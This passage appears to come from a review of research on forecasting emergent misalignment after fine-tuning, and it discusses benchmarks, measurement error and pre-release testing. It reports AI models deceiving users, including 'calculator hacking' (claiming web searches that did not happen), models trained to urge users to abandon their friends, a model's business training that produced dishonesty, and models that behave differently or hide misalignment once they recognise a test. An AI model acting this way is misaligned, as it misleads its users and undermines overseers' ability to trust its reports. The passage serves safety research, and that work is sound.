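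Confining misalignment to certain contexts does not remove it. Training on the educational version of the insecure code had seemed harmless when models were tested on the standard questions, but Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts.

### Type of task and subject

The training context also includes the type of task requested. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the subject and task of prompts independently. They created flawed datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarizing a passage). They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each dataset separately and tested them on all 12 combinations.

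Misalignment varied more with the task than with the subject, and was usually highest on the task in the training data. For an OLMo model, the average rate of misaligned answers across the 12 test sets ranged from 24.2% after training on summaries to 62.7% after training on tutoring. Grouping the same results by training subject gave a range of only 45.5% to 47.9%.

These averages show which training data caused the most misalignment, but not where it appeared. In a related experiment, models learned to imitate the misaligned ones on harmless prompts. A Llama model that imitated one trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 63.5% of requests for financial advice, but to only 18.0% of requests to summarize medical text. However, a Qwen model that imitated one trained on flawed medical tutoring was misaligned more often on medical advice (74.8%) than on financial tutoring (45.2%),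 so a shared task did not always predict misalignment better than a shared subject. Misalignment may spread easily between advice and tutoring because both can tell a user directly what to do.

Part of the difference between tasks comes from how much room a prompt leaves for a harmful answer. A request to summarize a math passage, for example, leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate 240 prompts on how much room they left, without seeing any responses, and the higher-rated prompts tended to get more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. A developer could collect these ratings before training and use them alongside the dataset's content to make a forecast.

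Forecasts that compare only subjects may not hold when the task changes. Mukherjee and colleagues' lines for unsafe behavior relate advice on one subject to advice on another, so they may not apply when a model trained on bad medical advice has to summarize a medical text.

Repairing the models depended much less on the task. Good examples from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whatever data had caused it. As in the experiments on multilingual refusal, these examples may have restored behavior from earlier safety training.

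### What earlier training leaves behind

Earlier training can change how a prompt affects what a model learns later. Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model to answer in capitals when its system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers. When they used "You are Bob." as the prompt for this training, the model learned much less of a tendency to answer in Spanish without the prompt, almost as if the prompt had asked for Spanish. The Alice prompt had a similar but weaker effect on capitals. A forecaster who knew only the final dataset would have no reason to expect either result.

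*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin et al., 2026) shows that the documents a model was trained on earlier can also determine which other behaviors a harmless fine-tuning dataset brings out. The researchers wrote 1,000 documents about each of three fictional characters, and gave each character two behaviors. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and encourages people to give up their human friends. Another, Quanquer, studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first of a character's behaviors, such as explaining science like a rubber duck.

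| Training | Rate of the second behavior |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the first behavior only | 0% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on the first behavior | 23% to 93% |

After both stages, models fine-tuned only to talk like a rubber duck urged users to abandon their friends. The effect was fairly specific. The second behavior appeared in 49% to 93% of Qwen's responses after fine-tuning on the matching behavior, but in at most 10% after fine-tuning on similar behaviors that the documents didn't mention, such as explaining science like Mickey Mouse.

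Two behaviors can be linked without appearing in the same document. Hahm and colleagues added documents linking the second behavior to a third, such as recommending whisky as a present for classmates. Fine-tuning on the first behavior then brought out the third in 64% to 100% of responses, although no document described the first and third together. The effect can also be one-way. Training the model to discourage friendships did not make it talk like a rubber duck, though the links for the other two characters worked in both directions.

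These experiments make the links unusually easy to learn, because the documents state them explicitly and make up half of the training text. The researchers did not test whether similar links form in a realistic pretraining mix. Still, the experiments show that the same fine-tuning data can have very different effects on two models that behaved identically on the relevant tests beforehand. Chen and colleagues' four-signal forecaster would give both models the same probability, because it uses the data and the starting rate but not the documents each model learned from.

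Askin and colleagues found a smaller effect of pretraining in models the size of GPT-2. They used artificial sequences in which each task had two valid answers, and arbitrarily labeled the second one misaligned. They trained the models to give the first answer everywhere, then to give the second on a single combination of task and subject. For the hardest task, the models gave the second answer on other combinations an average of about 7% of the time when such answers made up 32.5% of the pretraining examples, and 15% when they made up all of them. For the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

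A forecast from the dataset alone therefore omits some causes of a behavior's reach. The original model contains some information about those causes. Zhang and colleagues found that its activations on test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterward. But comparing the data with a vector for the unwanted trait may not reveal a learned link between that trait and another behavior. Hahm and colleagues steered the Qwen model toward one of two linked behaviors after removing any overlap with the vector for the other, and the other still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of responses.

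Prompting the model may be a more practical check. When Hahm and colleagues asked for the first behavior in a system prompt, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of responses from the models trained on the documents and in none from the original model. A developer could do the same with the behavior they plan to train, using the starting model and a broad set of test questions. But if none of the questions gives the model a chance to discourage a friendship, the test won't reveal that link.

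## How reliable are the measurements that forecasts are judged against?

Researchers score forecasts against measured behavior rates, which contain errors, so even a perfect forecast of a model's true behavior would not match them exactly. A low score can therefore result from measurement error even when the predictor is good.

### Too few answers and too few questions

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of its answers, and researchers sample 100 of them. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

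√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/100) = 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. A second sample could easily give 3% or 7%. Halving the error takes 400 answers, and reducing it to half a point takes 1,900. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 3.1 points, so a measured rise from 5% to 8% could easily be chance.

The formula understates the error when many answers come from a few questions. Suppose one question in eight draws misaligned answers 40% of the time and the others never do. The average rate is 5%, but a test of eight randomly chosen questions may include none that draw misaligned answers, or two. Its standard error is at least 4.7 points, however many answers the researchers sample for each question. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

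Zhang and colleagues show how much the number of questions matters. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under different learning-rate schedules, then compared each run's training loss with its alignment score (0 to 100) on questions about harmful subjects. They sampled 100 answers to each question. The last column gives the largest margin by which any run's alignment score exceeded that of a run with higher training loss.

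| Number of questions | Correlation between loss and alignment | Largest exception, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.44 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 4.1 |
| 320 | 0.84 | 1.5 |

When misalignment is measured with 24 questions, one schedule seems to teach the financial advice better than another while causing much less misalignment. With 320 questions, that advantage almost disappears, and training loss predicts broad misalignment well. The choice of questions also matters. On 24 questions from the original emergent misalignment study, the correlation was 0.83, perhaps because those questions separate the runs more clearly, but the largest exception was still 16 points.

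Lower training loss also usually went with more misalignment in Zhang and colleagues' other experiments, which used two Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4, with flawed data on code, medicine, finance, car repair and chemistry. In some cases the loss fell quickly and then leveled off, so it could no longer be used to tell runs apart.

### Different training runs and different judges

Results vary between training runs, and adding more test questions does not remove that variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions, repeating each run with five random seeds. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each copy fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the rate for a Llama model was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. If the five copies had been identical, sampling error alone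 would typically have produced a range of about 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised the rate for every combination of model and dataset, so the direction of the effect was more stable than its size.

The judge adds further error. Studies of emergent misalignment usually count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. When Gupta and colleagues rescored answers from a model fine-tuned on legal data, the misalignment rate was 26.9% under this rule but 42.0% if they also counted the roughly 15% of answers that scored exactly 30. When they instead averaged over all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, the rate was 32.7% under either rule. Changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini also raised the rate from 3.7% to 8.0% for a model trained on unpopular artistic tastes.

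Scoring choices such as the cutoff affect the measured rate of a behavior more than whether fine-tuning appears to raise or lower it. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that, across four models and three tasks, moving the cutoff anywhere from 50 to 90 changed the misalignment rates but not the pattern of change from before fine-tuning to after.

### The cap on correlation

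Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between the things measured. Researchers can estimate it by measuring everything twice and correlating the two sets of results. Independent noise makes each set of values more spread out without making the two sets vary together, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

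The true correlation between two measures cannot exceed 1, so their observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the example of two measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, whose observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed about 0.85.

A fixed formula gives the same forecast every time, so the forecast's reliability is 1 and its correlation with the measured outcome is capped at the square root of the outcome's reliability. Cumlin (2026) derives a similar limit in *Rho-Perfect* for predicting people's ratings of speech quality, to separate problems with a model from problems with the data.

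In the following invented example, the true rates of a group of fine-tuned models average 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Measuring each rate from 100 independent answers adds an error of about 2.2 points. In the last two rows, repeating the training would also change each rate, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Answers per model | Variation between runs | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
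|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | None | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 2 points | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 0.67 | 0.82 |

When results vary between runs, even unlimited answers would raise the cap only to 0.83, because a forecaster cannot know before training how a particular run will turn out.

A judge's errors limit forecasts of its scores for single answers in the same way. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand and found a correlation of about 0.60 with their judge's scores. If the human and judge scores were equally reliable and had independent errors, each set would have a reliability of 0.60, and no forecast could correlate above 0.77 with the judge's scores. Averaging over many answers raises this limit but does not remove a bias that the judge repeats.

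Measurement noise can't explain every weak result. Liu and colleagues' best forecasts of how training on one value affects others had a correlation of 0.45 with the outcomes. But their transfer matrices, which record those effects, correlated at 0.87 or more between different models trained the same way, so the measurements must be about that reliable or better. A perfect predictor could therefore have reached about 0.93, and most of the shortfall comes from the predictor. This assumes that the matrices do not share errors, which they might if the same judge made the same mistakes on both models.

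*Measured or Real?* (2026) warns that two scores from one training run share that run's noise, which inflates their correlation. This applies to Mukherjee and colleagues' lines, because a run that happens to learn more bad advice may show more of it both in-domain and out-of-domain. Their method can still work, because a developer measures the in-domain rate of the same model whose out-of-domain rate they want to predict. But the correlation would overstate how well one run's in-domain rate predicts another run's out-of-domain rate.

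### Effects of answer length

A repeatable measurement can still have a misleading cause. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tested how easily a model moves in and out of emergent misalignment. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky answers to 6,000 financial questions, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. At regular intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight unrelated questions.

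The first stage made the model misaligned. As few as 40 safe examples then removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, according to their summary, and risky advice could make the realigned model misaligned again.

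A forecaster who considered only the content of the safe answers would have made the same forecast for both versions and been wrong about one. The study covers one model and mainly one dataset, and its eight questions are too few to measure the rates precisely. It is stronger evidence against claims about how easily misalignment can be repaired than against emergent misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. They conclude that earlier work may have overstated how robust the effect is.

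### One rate, many kinds of misbehavior

Most studies reduce broad misalignment to a single rate. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues released EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight behaviors separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They applied it to 104 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of eight open models and 13 datasets.

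For each behavior, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The formula makes a small rise count for more when the starting rate is high. Gemma 4 31B's deception rate, for example, started at 70%, so a rise of 12 points counts as a shift of about 0.4.

Two controls help isolate emergent misalignment. The first excludes in-domain content. The researchers assigned each test item a subject and removed any item whose subject appeared in the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on insecure code, for example, is not asked to write malware. Two datasets directly taught hallucination or sycophancy, so for these the researchers left the trained behavior out of the total. They also dropped any behavior with fewer than 100 items left. Filtering for the science dataset, for instance, left only 49 items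 about weapons of mass destruction.

The second control accounts for the effects of fine-tuning in general. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained another copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. The average shift was 0.23 for the flawed datasets and −0.02 for the controls, so the flawed answers caused most of the change. The exception was a Ministral model, which shifted by 0.28 after training on secure code, the control for insecure code. This control was also the weakest match because most of its prompts were different. The researchers also tested the models on knowledge, mathematics and instruction following to check that they had not just become less capable. Training on the flawed datasets lowered these scores by 1.4 points on average, too little to explain the shifts.

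Domingues and colleagues then compared the usual single rate, from the eight original questions, with the shifts in the eight behaviors. The rate tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that they counted as having the same rate, the median gap on the behavior where the two differed most was 0.28, and the gap exceeded 0.20 in 68% of pairs. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the original questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, so a forecast of "no effect" would have been correct on the original questions but wrong on discrimination.

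Repeatedly sampling the test items for the same model typically produced a gap of only 0.07, so a limited number of items cannot explain a gap of 0.28. Differences between training runs might explain some of it, because the researchers trained each combination only once. The judges are another weak point. Deception showed the largest gap in 63% of the pairs that differed by more than 0.20, yet on deception the two judges agreed poorly with a human annotator, scoring 0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These agreement scores come from a few dozen answers at most, many of which the researchers chose because they were hard to judge.

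### Reproducing an effect and reproducing its size

Despite these doubts, there is good evidence from many groups that emergent misalignment is reproducible, especially when the training data is bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after training on medical, financial and sports advice, using 168 out-of-domain prompts. Li and colleagues found the effect in several model families, and seven of the eight models in EMERGE showed a clear average shift. The eighth, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because the LoRA weights reached less of its unusual architecture.

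The evidence is weaker for insecure code, which had a consistent effect in only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models. Training on harmless data can also cause some misalignment. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on unpopular artistic tastes and found that 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of training on insecure code. Zhang and colleagues found that training models on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum also caused broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted answers.

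Reproducing an effect shows that it exists, but forecasters also have to predict how large it will be, in which model and in which behavior. The existing data can support a forecast that fine-tuning on bad medical advice will make a model noticeably worse on other subjects. They are a much poorer test of whether the rate will be 5% or 10%, because a different judge or random seed could turn one into the other.

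### What a forecast should aim at

A sound target for a forecast would specify the model, the data, the training method and the length of training, as well as the judge, its instructions and the cutoff. It would use a large set of questions fixed in advance, with a rule for removing in-domain ones. It would measure each behavior separately and count only the change beyond what training on matched harmless data causes, with a check for lost ability. The questions should also resemble the intended use, since GPT-4.1's behavior in conversation hardly improved when forecasts of its multiple-choice failures fell.

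For example, a forecaster could predict how much fine-tuning raises the share of coherent answers that two named judges both call deceptive, averaged over five training runs. The test might use 400 fixed questions outside medicine and compare the fine-tuned models with five copies trained on good answers to the same medical prompts. The forecaster should also predict the spread between runs, because a developer will release one particular model, and some of the side effects in Ye and colleagues' collection did not recur on retraining.

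Researchers would also need to report how reliable the outcomes are, so that readers can compare a predictor's score with the highest score that reliability allows. Domingues and colleagues say that repeating all 104 combinations would have taken substantially more computing time. Retraining a random sample would take less time and still give a rough estimate of how much of each measured shift would recur.

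## What could a developer do with such forecasts before release?

A developer has to decide which tests to run, whether to change the training data, and whether the model is safe enough to release. Under some simplifying assumptions, the developer can use a correlation to estimate how many harmful cases a forecast would miss, though the correlation doesn't directly settle any of these decisions.

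### From a correlation to an error rate

Suppose a forecaster ranks languages by their expected rate of harmful answers and calls the top half risky. Some of those languages will turn out to belong in the safer half. If forecasts and outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each forms a bell curve and a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud, the share of such mistakes depends only on the correlation r:

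share on the wrong side of the median = arccos(r)/π

To see why, put both quantities on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outcome then equals r times the forecast plus √(1 − r²) times independent noise. If we plot the noise against the forecast, points are equally likely in every direction from the center. One line through the center separates high forecasts from low ones, another separates high outcomes from low ones, and the angle between the lines is arccos(r). High forecasts fill a half circle, which has an angle of π, and the mistaken ones fill a wedge of it with an angle of arccos(r), so their share is arccos(r)/π. By symmetry, the same share of the languages called safe will fall in the riskier half.

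Suppose a team can safety-test only 10 of 50 languages and chooses the ten with the highest forecast risk. The table uses three correlations from earlier sections, although the second and third come from forecasts about values. The "ten worst" are the languages with the highest actual rates of harmful answers, and the last two columns give approximate averages.

| Forecast | r | Wrong side of the median | Ten worst: found by the tests | Ten worst: in the half ranked safest |
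|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, for detoxification | 0.73 | 24% | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Best activation-based vectors, for values | 0.45 | 35% | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Written descriptions, for values | 0.05 | 48% | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.73 would nearly triple the number of bad languages that ten tests find. But the confidence interval for that correlation is wide, from about 0.4 to 0.9, which corresponds to error rates from 37% down to 14%.

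Real behavior rates may not follow a bell curve either. After English-only refusal training, for example, the larger Llama model had low rates of harmful answers in most languages but 19.8% in Slovenian. When most of the danger lies in one or two languages, an average error rate is a poor guide to the chance that a forecast will miss them.

### Ordering the tests

Even with a correlation of 0.73, about four of the ten worst languages would be among the 40 that the team did not test, so each untested language would have about a 10% chance, on average, of being one of the ten worst. Testing another language is worthwhile if this chance, multiplied by the cost of missing a bad language, is greater than the cost of the test. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a test, leaving a language untested has an expected cost equal to that of five tests. The team could justify stopping after ten languages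 only if a miss cost less than about ten times as much as a test.

Missing a harm in one language is usually much worse than testing that language unnecessarily, which takes some computing time and perhaps a few days of a native speaker's work. A missed harm can affect everyone who uses the model in that language until somebody reports it, and reports may take longer to reach a developer with few staff who understand the language. A low forecast is therefore a reason to test a language later, but not to release the model in it untested. If the budget covers only ten languages, the team could run automated tests in all 50 and save expert review for the ten with the highest forecast risk, or delay release in the other 40.

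The team should also run one or two of its tests on languages picked at random from those ranked safe. If it tests only the languages ranked risky, it will find false alarms but never problems in languages ranked safe, and the forecast may seem more reliable than it is. Over several releases, the random tests would show how often the safe rankings are wrong.

### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

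Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on May 28, reports that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. Ye and colleagues say the data looked like ordinary training data and that Anthropic discovered the problem after deployment.

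Removing the training had a drawback. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. The table shows the final balances at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 did not repeat its predecessor's misaligned behavior in the simulation, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic attributes both changes to the missing training. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing their balances gives only a rough measure of the effect of removing that training.

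Some of the methods reviewed here might have flagged the problem. Dishonesty is an obvious trait to check for, unlike a fondness for goblins, and training a model to negotiate well might reward bluffing. An AI model reading the data might have raised this possibility, and the data might have scored high on a persona vector for dishonesty. But the data is proprietary, and no one published a forecast before the training, so this is speculation in hindsight.

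The type of training may also have ruled out some methods. Anthropic discusses the case as an example of how "training environments" affect alignment, which suggests that the model was trained with reinforcement learning. If so, a forecaster would have no fixed set of responses to read or compare with a persona vector, because the model writes its own during training. The developer could instead sample responses from the starting model, score them with the planned reward, and check whether dishonest responses tend to score higher. OpenAI used a similar comparison to find the cause of ChatGPT's goblins, though only after they had appeared. Checking the starting model's responses would miss any dishonest tactic that the model learns later in training.

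A warning would have justified testing the trained model's honesty outside business tasks before release, and training a smaller model with and without the business data to see whether that data caused the difference. It would not have justified deleting the business training, because false alarms are common and the training was useful. Chen and colleagues say that forecasts need to improve before they can reliably guide the selection of training data, and their own filtering experiments had mixed results.

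### When safety training does not spread

A developer also needs to know whether good behavior will spread far enough. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment about one company's models, so a forecaster can't use it to predict which training will fail to spread. But Lindsey also says the team's work is needed now partly to anticipate how training will shape alignment, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet have a dependable way to do this.

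Narrow improvement is dangerous because developers can mistake it for a broader fix. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that training on situations close to a test can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Chen and colleagues also warn that repeating safety training after each failed test can overfit a model to those tests and might even teach it to hide its misalignment.

A developer could record two forecasts before safety training, one for a test similar to the training data and one for a very different test that nobody will use for training. If only the results on the similar test improve, the training did not generalize to the different one, and the developer should not treat the improvement as evidence of general safety.

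### Simulating deployment with the trained model

The main alternative to forecasting from data is to train the model and test it before release. Most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected to provoke failures, so they don't show how often those failures will occur in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI developed to estimate this frequency:

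1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for new kinds of misbehavior, and use AI graders to count the known kinds.
4. Treat each measured rate as a forecast of the rate after release, then check it against real conversations with the same graders.

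The researchers tested the method on GPT-5-series models using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the method included an improvement made after that model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

Among behaviors whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of prohibited content that OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much. The table shows how often the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer to the real rate than two simpler forecasts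 were.

| Simulation was closer than | Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming the previous model's rate | 8 of 11 behaviors | 3 of 9 |
| Forecast from difficult prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

By the scoring rule the researchers chose in advance, the simulation was no better on average than assuming nothing would change. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so even a forecast of no change can correlate strongly with the outcomes. Converting 0.91 into an error rate of 14% would describe how well the simulation separates common behaviors from rare ones, but not how well it predicts whether a new model will be worse.

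The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own real conversations. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for any behavior would have been about 2.5-fold.

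Simulated conversations were also much harder to recognize as tests than traditional tests were, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. An AI detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. For simulated conversations, this rate and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real conversations.

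Conversations in which a model edits files or uses online services are harder to reproduce, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage. The researchers used another AI model to imitate those systems' responses. At first, a detector mistook the simulated conversation for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. When the imitating model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to online services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about chance.

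Simulation measures the actual trained model, so it doesn't depend on a theory of how behavior spreads. But it comes too late to prevent a bad training run, and it covers uncommon situations poorly. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. If one conversation in 10,000 is in Yoruba, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten in Yoruba, too few to estimate how often the answers are harmful. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for this when calculating the overall rate. Forecasts made before training could help developers decide where the simulation should sample more.

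### Forecasting without access to the weights

A company that fine-tunes a commercial model through the provider's interface has the training data and can sample the model's answers, but it usually can't see activations or gradients. It could still use these methods:

| Method | What it requires | Model needed |
|---|---|---|
| Language distances | Database entries | None |
| System prompt describing the planned behavior | Broad test questions and a judge | Original |
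| AI reader with four signals | Training data and results from earlier fine-tuning | Original |
| Pilot on an open model | Training data and computing power | Open substitute |
| Line from the in-domain rate | A line calibrated on similar data with the same judge | Fine-tuned |
| Deployment simulation | Public conversations and a grader | Fine-tuned |

Of these methods, the four-signal forecaster is the most accurate one tested at predicting alignment failures before training. It needs only sampled answers from the original model. Chen and colleagues have released their code and data, so a company could get the failures' base rates without repeating their fine-tuning runs.

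A company could also compute persona vectors, gradients or retrieval scores on an open model, much as researchers used mBERT's representations to choose source languages for XLM-R. It is less clear whether such a persona vector would predict how a commercial model with different training will change.

Outside auditors often have even less information, because they can't see the training data. Chen and colleagues note that forecasting would suit proposals under which developers publish their training data but keep the weights private. Until developers do this, auditors can test only the finished model. Williams and colleagues examined how well auditors could do that using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had three GPT-5-series models each write new final responses to 100,000 of the conversations.

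Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the graders couldn't read it either, the average error for misaligned actions such as deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference was not statistically significant. The forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' models, because WildChat's conversations came from users of older versions of ChatGPT. Those conversations are also ordinary chat, so the results don't show whether public data could predict the behavior of agents that edit files and use other tools.
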